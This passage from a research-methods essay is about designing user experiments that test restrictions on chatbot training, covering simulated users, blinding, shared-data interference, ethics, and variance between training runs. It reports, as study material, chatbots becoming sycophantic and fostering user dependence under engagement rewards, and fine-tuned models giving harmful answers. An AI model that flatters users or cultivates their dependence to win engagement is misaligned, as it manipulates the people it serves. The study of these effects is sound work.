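The simulated users' average scores for the four models closely matched the human scores, with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to reach with only four models. The simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the models in the same order as people did. Those who read the real conversations swapped the two tuned models, which were the hardest pair to separate.

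Simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. They picked the real person's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading that person's conversations and 32.3% of the time after having their own, compared with 25% for random guessing. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

Simulated users also tended to discuss subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion or recent news. The model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic after a real user became more flattering towards it, but slightly less sycophantic after a simulated user did. Overall, the models were 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users than with real ones, a difference nearly as large as the one tuning made. An experimenter who tested one arm on people and the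 other on simulated users could easily mistake that difference for an effect of training.

GPT-4o is an old model, and these simulated users relied on simple role-play instructions, so better simulators may do better. But other research has found similar problems. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people from four countries on retail support tasks. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations overstated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, and they were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. It reports that simulated users made tasks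 easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas people expressed dissatisfaction.

Simulated users are good enough for finding faults in the set-up, checking that the arms behave differently and dropping a version that is clearly worse. They can't replace people when the arms differ only slightly, when the effect depends on the kind of user, or when the study is about dependence. A language model playing a lonely person can fill in the questionnaire, but its answers are only a prediction of what might happen to someone.

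### Blinding when the models sound different

Blinding means keeping participants from knowing which arm they are in, so that their expectations don't influence their answers. A label such as "Model A" hides a model's name but not its tone, so participants may notice if the restricted model is less effusive. Making the two models sound alike would remove part of the effect under study.

The experimenter should therefore aim to keep participants from knowing whether a friendly tone marks the restricted or the unrestricted version. It's fine if they notice that the model is friendly. Hiding what the tone indicates is easier in a between-person design, because someone with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

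People can still form beliefs about their arm, including wrong ones. In the steering trial, people whose model had a memory clearly noticed, rating its personalisation at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among people whose model had none. But even in the group without memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the relationship-avoiding ones.

Medical researchers check blinding by asking participants to guess their arm, usually with "don't know" as an option. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* points out that researchers have to plan this question before the trial. They can summarise the answers for each arm with the Bang blinding index:

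index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone who answered, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 means equal numbers guessed correctly and wrongly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly. The guesses below come from *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, a study of a fertility procedure.

| Arm | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
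|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real procedure | 89 | 18 | 32 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 72 | 40 | 27 | 0.23 |

An index of up to 0.30 is commonly taken as a sign of successful blinding, so blinding succeeded in the placebo arm and failed in the other. Each arm needs its own score because people in both arms often hold the same belief about what they received. *Blinding Measured*, a review of 54 acupuncture studies, found an average index of 0.34 for real acupuncture and −0.20 for the sham version, which means people in both groups tended to think they had received the real treatment.

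Users' guesses about which version they have may also reflect how much they like it. In PRISM-X, participants picked the opening reply that felt most personalised to them, and in 79.4% of rounds it was also the reply they liked best. If users think of the unrestricted version as the full product, satisfied users may guess that they have it, regardless of any clues in the model's tone.

Asking early reduces this problem because the model has had less time to affect people, but the question may make them suspicious for the rest of the study. The fertility study randomly assigned women to guess early or late. A chatbot study could ask a random half of each arm after the first week and everyone at the end.

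If many users guess their arm correctly, the experimenter shouldn't analyse only those who guessed wrong. Users guess after the treatment, so this would introduce the same bias as matching them by their ratings. A better check is to tell a small random group in each arm, truthfully, which version they have. If their outcomes are similar to those of users who weren't told, knowing the arm probably didn't matter much.

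### When each arm trains the other

Researchers who randomly assign people to arms usually assume that one person's result doesn't depend on which arm other people are in. That assumption fails if both models keep learning from the same pool of user data. Users of the unrestricted model may reward flattering replies, and the restricted model would then learn from those conversations.

Suppose a restriction would lower average dependence from 40 to 34 if a company applied it for all users. Of those 6 points, 2 come directly from the reward and 4 from what each model later learns from its own users' conversations. If both models instead learn from an equal mix of conversations from the two arms, average dependence falls to 38 in the unrestricted arm and rises to 36 in the restricted arm. The measured effect is then −2 rather than −6.

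The best evidence for this comes from recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts people see. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which whole countries received either the usual algorithm or a new one that promoted recent content. Both algorithms learned from shared data. In countries with the usual algorithm, people also watched more of the recent content if their tastes overlapped with those of the countries with the new one. The researchers call the error that shared data causes in such tests "symbiosis bias". They acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if data from the new algorithm had changed the usual one.

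Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win. Li and colleagues analyse a "greedy" algorithm that always picks whatever has worked best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor choice because it never tries the alternatives. In a test with shared data, it learns from the other algorithm's trials, but the failures count only against the other algorithm, so the greedy one can win. If the worse algorithm is worse because it tries too many alternatives, the better one still wins.

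One suggested check is for companies that gradually expand a test. If moving more users to the apparent winner worsens the average result across all users, the test has probably ranked the versions in the wrong order. This problem may be smaller for a chat model that changes every few weeks than for recommender systems, which often update continuously.

The simplest remedy is to freeze both models and keep the study's conversations out of any training until the study ends. The experiment then measures the effect of two fixed versions, but not how each would have changed by learning from its own users. Those changes may account for much of the harm from an engagement reward.

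To include that effect, the experimenter can let each model keep learning from its own users' data only. Brennan and colleagues say that an experiment should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm and suppress the loop between them. But each model then has less data, which may make it worse. If only 10% of users are in the restricted arm, that model learns from a ninth as much data as the other, and its users may fare differently for that reason alone. The experimenter can avoid this imbalance by making the arms equal in size and leaving everyone else out of the comparison.

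Some methods keep part of the shared data. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) estimates how likely each record is to come from either arm and weights it accordingly during training. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) let one ad-bidding algorithm learn from another's records only when the two would have made similar choices. In a live test, this kept business results closer to those of an uncontaminated reference model than full sharing or full separation did. Adapting this method to chat would require a way to decide when two long replies are similar enough.

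### Giving people a version that may harm them

An experimenter who expects the restriction to protect people also expects users in the unrestricted arm to do worse. The best justification for assigning anyone to that arm is real uncertainty about which version is better, since the restricted model may be less useful without being any safer. The assignment is also easier to justify if the unrestricted model is no riskier than the product people already use. It would be much harder to justify training a model to be unusually manipulative and giving it to people who had never used a chatbot.

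Participants should know about the suspected harm before they agree to take part. The consent form can describe both versions and their possible risks without breaking the blinding, as long as it doesn't reveal who gets which. Phang and colleagues report that an outside ethics board approved the trial OpenAI ran with MIT, and that participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data.

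Excluding lonely or distressed people would make the study safer but remove the people the restriction is most likely to help. A compromise is to start with people at low risk and admit others, with closer monitoring, once the early results look acceptable.

In one small trial, described in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), people chatted in batches of ten, partly so that researchers could monitor the conversations live. Live monitoring is impractical with thousands of people over two months. The steering trial gave everyone a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical problems. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who is becoming dependent may not see the dependence as harm.

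*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) argues that letting people withdraw isn't enough, because harmful reliance can develop quickly. It recommends that the chatbot watch for warning signs and steer people towards disengaging, with alerts sent to the researchers. In a comparison of arms, this safeguard would itself be a restriction. If it intervened more often in the unrestricted arm, it would hide some of the difference the study was meant to find. The experimenter should use the same trigger in both arms and treat how often it fires as an outcome.

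The independent monitors also need a rule for stopping the whole study. Suppose halfway through, with 1,000 people in each arm, 5 people in the restricted arm and 20 in the unrestricted arm have had a serious crisis. The p-value is about 0.003. The study would stop under a threshold of p < 0.01 but continue under p < 0.001, a common threshold for ending medical trials early. For harm, the looser threshold is better, although it will stop more studies because of chance differences. Anyone in crisis should be able to stop using the model immediately, whatever the totals are.

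Ending the study can also hurt participants, including those outside the arm suspected of causing harm. In the steering trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Moving attached users to a different version may also distress them. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, found that a change of model was a topic that needed extra care. Participants should therefore know from the start when their access will end or change, and have someone to contact afterwards.

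### Paid volunteers and ordinary users

Most of the people in these experiments were paid to chat, which affects who takes part and how they behave. The steering trial paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and 91% of those who began talking to the models stayed to the end. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who already used the companion app Character.AI, 37.1% returned for a second questionnaire about a year later, and a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. The survey's longer follow-up explains some of the difference, but payment keeps people talking to a model they would otherwise have abandoned.

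Volunteers may also hold back. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave people the companion app Replika with a daily task and reminders, and asked them, for security, not to tell it anything sensitive or identifying. This was sensible, but people who confide in a companion app use it quite differently.

A representative sample contains few of the heaviest users. Before the steering trial, only 4% of participants used AI for companionship or emotional support every day. That is about 80 of the 2,028, or 16 for each of the five versions, far too few to show whether they react differently from other users.

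A developer could instead recruit people who already use its chatbot, ask for their consent and randomly assign which version their usual app runs. It would pay them for answering surveys but not for chatting, so they could use the model as much or as little as they liked. People who agree to this may still differ from those who refuse, for instance by being less concerned about privacy. The developer can compare the two groups' past use, and recruit more heavy users if too few agree.

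## Repeating the training run

Recruiting more users makes a comparison of two trained models more precise, but it reveals little about how another pair of training runs would have turned out. The model samples its replies at random, and training can reinforce only the replies it samples. A second run with the same reward, data and starting checkpoint therefore produces a somewhat different model. If a study makes a claim about a training method but trains only one model per arm, its sample size is one per arm, regardless of how many people use each model.

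### Why more users can't fix it

This problem also arises in medical trials that treat whole groups of people. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues criticised one such trial in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (2023). The trial, in Thailand, gave a therapy to one group of older adults with depressive symptoms and compared them with one other group. The two groups might have differed anyway, and the data can't separate that difference from the effect of the therapy. The critics argue that such a study shouldn't count as a randomised trial.

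A chatbot study can assign users one by one, so a closer parallel is a trial in which therapists treat individually assigned patients. Flight, Allison and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* that patients of the same therapist may have similar results because of that therapist's skill or enthusiasm. Similarly, everyone who uses one trained model is exposed to its quirks.

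Suppose each arm has K training runs, and n people use the model from each run. The variance of the estimated difference between the arms is

2 × (σ²run/K + σ²user/(K × n))

Here σrun is the standard deviation of the average outcome from one run to another, and σuser is the standard deviation of outcomes among users of the same model. Adding users shrinks only the second term. The table assumes σuser is 1 and σrun is 0.1.

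| Runs per arm | Users per run | Users per arm | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.148 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.141 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.063 |

With one training run per arm, adding users barely reduces the error, no matter how many are added. Training five models per arm and splitting the same 1,000 users among them nearly halves it.

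Ignoring the run variance would give a standard error of 0.045 for the first row. Even if the restriction had no effect, the difference between the arms would then be significant about 55% of the time. With 10,000 users per arm, this would rise to about 85%, because a larger study is more likely to detect the chance difference between the two models.

The model preregistration entry has the same weakness. Its outcome has a standard deviation of 20 points, so the same ratio gives a run standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% interval for the training effect would then be about ±5.7 points instead of ±1.2. Detecting a 2-point effect with 90% power would take at least 21 runs per arm, even with unlimited users.

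### How much training runs differ

The run standard deviation of 0.1 is an assumption, and measuring the real value would take a user study with many trained models. The published evidence here comes from automated tests, which measure how much the models vary but not how much their users' outcomes vary.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared two rewards in reinforcement learning from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to decide whether to speak in a group conversation or stay silent. One reward depended only on whether the decision was right, and the other added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. To measure how much the finished models relied on their reasoning, the researchers replaced all the reasoning with filler text or kept only its first half. The table shows how many more decisions changed with the filler, in percentage points.

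| Run | Accuracy reward | Accuracy reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.6 | +8.0 |
| 2 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| 3 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

Each of the six results was statistically significant by itself, including the negative one. A team that had trained only the second pair would have concluded that the bonus raised reliance on reasoning by 18 points, and a team that had trained only the third, that it lowered reliance by 4.7 points. The average difference over all the runs is 5.6 points with a standard error of about 5.4, so the effect of the bonus is unclear.

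Sycophancy can vary between runs too, as it did when Zhang and colleagues repeated their training with simulated users.

Benchmark scores are sometimes much steadier. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports average maths scores of 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% for three runs of a standard reinforcement learning method. But runs with similar scores may behave differently. Across three runs of the same method in *QLPO* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.5 points for accuracy, less than 1% of the average, and about 12% of the average for reply length. Users would be more likely to notice the variation in length.

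Results from supervised fine-tuning also vary between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the paper's benchmark. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, but all three models reasoned in Greek. An experimenter therefore can't assume that two measures vary equally between runs.

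Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variance. The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points, but a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The low score may reflect an occasional training failure, which a formula based on ordinary scatter describes badly.

A single run can still get the direction right when the effect is large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. But in every combination, fine-tuning made the model substantially more compliant than before.

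### What to vary between runs

Changing the seed varies only the parts of training that depend on it. In *WinDOM* (2026), the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order and the random sampling of its answers, but all three runs began from the same checkpoint. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeats from a shared starting point don't measure how much the results would vary if researchers also repeated the earlier stages. A shared checkpoint is appropriate for testing a restriction on the last stage of one model's training, but the result applies only to that checkpoint.

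The experimenter should also vary the reward model, because its training involves chance too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes reward models trained on the same data with different seeds, which changed the starting values of their output layer and the order of the data. Reward models can differ more when they come from different pretraining runs. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), two such models disagreed on the best of 16 replies more than half the time, and each chat model trained on one reward model's scores became closely fitted to that reward model's preferences.

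If every run uses the same reward model, its mistakes will affect all of them and the variance between runs will look too small. An experimenter could train five helpfulness reward models and use each in one restricted and one unrestricted run. Each unrestricted run would also need its own separately trained engagement model.

Pairing the runs in this way may also make the comparison more precise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods using the same three seeds for both. With the smaller model, each method's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point across seeds, but the gaps between the methods were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Using the pairing in the analysis reduces the standard error of the average gap from 0.44 to 0.10 points. Pairing may help less in other experiments, because runs with the same seed can diverge once the models write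 different replies.

### What the analysis must treat as random

The analysis should treat runs and users as random samples, with each user belonging to one run, and the restriction as fixed, because the experimenter chose it. In this invented example, 200 people used each of ten models, and the runs weren't paired. The figures are average dependence scores, from 0 to 100.

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
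|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 43 | 38 | 42 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| Restricted | 36 | 39 | 34 | 38 | 33 | 36 |

The simplest correct analysis compares the five averages in one arm with the five in the other, and gives an effect of −4 points (95% interval −7.7 to −0.3). Treating the 2,000 users as independent would give an interval from −5.8 to −2.2, which is much too narrow for a claim about the training. A single pair of these runs could have given any result from −10 to +2.

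A mixed model, which estimates the variation between runs and between users together, would also let the experimenter adjust for each person's dependence before the study. It needs several runs as well, because with one run per arm, no statistical method can estimate the variance between runs from the study's own data.

The variance formula assumes that runs vary equally in both arms, but a restriction could make training more or less predictable. In *PRIOR* (2026), accuracy over three runs had a standard deviation of 0.19 points for models trained from one starting point and 1.08 points for those trained from another. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. An experimenter can avoid assuming equal variances by using Welch's version of the t-test.

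### When training is expensive

Farquhar and colleagues could run five or ten seeds per arm because their tasks were small. Large runs take far more compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes comparisons in which each run took 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). At that scale, five runs in each of two arms would take 160,000 GPU-hours.

The researchers ran their main recipe three times instead of repeating every version. They estimated an error margin of ±0.02 in the final pass rate and used the repeats to judge differences between other runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took a similar approach, using one run for most settings and five for a setting that had varied unusually widely in earlier work. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show how much other settings or models would vary.

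A developer can also repeat both arms with a smaller model and test the resulting models without users. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1 point between seeds, compared with 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter model. The training conditions ranked in the same order across seeds. If smaller models also vary more in chat, using one would tend to overestimate the variance between runs of the larger model, which is safer than underestimating it.

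At full size, the developer might train four models per arm but release only two of them to users. Offline tests can identify runs that fail a stability check written in advance, such as one for answers in the wrong format. The developer should then choose at random among the models that pass, because the least sycophantic ones would not represent what the training typically produces. The report should give the number of failures in each arm, since making training fail more often would be a real drawback of the restriction.

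Two runs per arm are still too few for a general conclusion. With 500 users per run and the earlier standard deviations, the standard error is 0.11. But the experimenter has to estimate the variance between runs from only four models, so the 95% interval extends about 0.47 either side of the estimate. Agreement between two pairs is also weak evidence, because their differences would have the same sign half the time even if the restriction did nothing.

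### A claim about two models or about a restriction

With one run per arm, the experimenter should claim only that people fared better with one model than with the other. Variance between training runs doesn't affect that claim. A developer choosing which of two finished models to release needs only that comparison. If the developer plans to use the same restriction in the next update, it also needs to know what happens when the training is repeated.

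By this standard, Liang and colleagues' shop experiment and Meta's test of Love reactions showed differences between particular models, because each tested only one trained model per arm on people. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with another model, and at Meta a larger weight on Love reactions produced a larger increase in them.

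Supporting a claim about a restriction in general also requires testing it on several base models. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers trained ten models on insecure code and six for each comparison condition, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried similar training on 12 open models, with two seeds each. Only two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three more with just one.

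Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who had repeated the experiment many times on a small model might have obtained a precise estimate and concluded that there was no effect.

The starting checkpoint can matter even within one family of models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers to survey questions ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions brought every version to balance. Preference training on an even mix left them close to where they had started.

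To test the general claim, an experimenter can train both arms from each of several base models and treat the base models as random too. Suppose the restriction changes dependence by −4, −3, −5 and +1 points in four base models. The average change is −2.75 points, but the 95% interval is −6.9 to +1.4, so the restriction might not help in the next model. More runs from the same four models would do little to narrow that interval if the effects truly differ between models. With twelve runs, a developer would learn more about the restriction in general from one run per arm on six base models than from six runs per arm on one.
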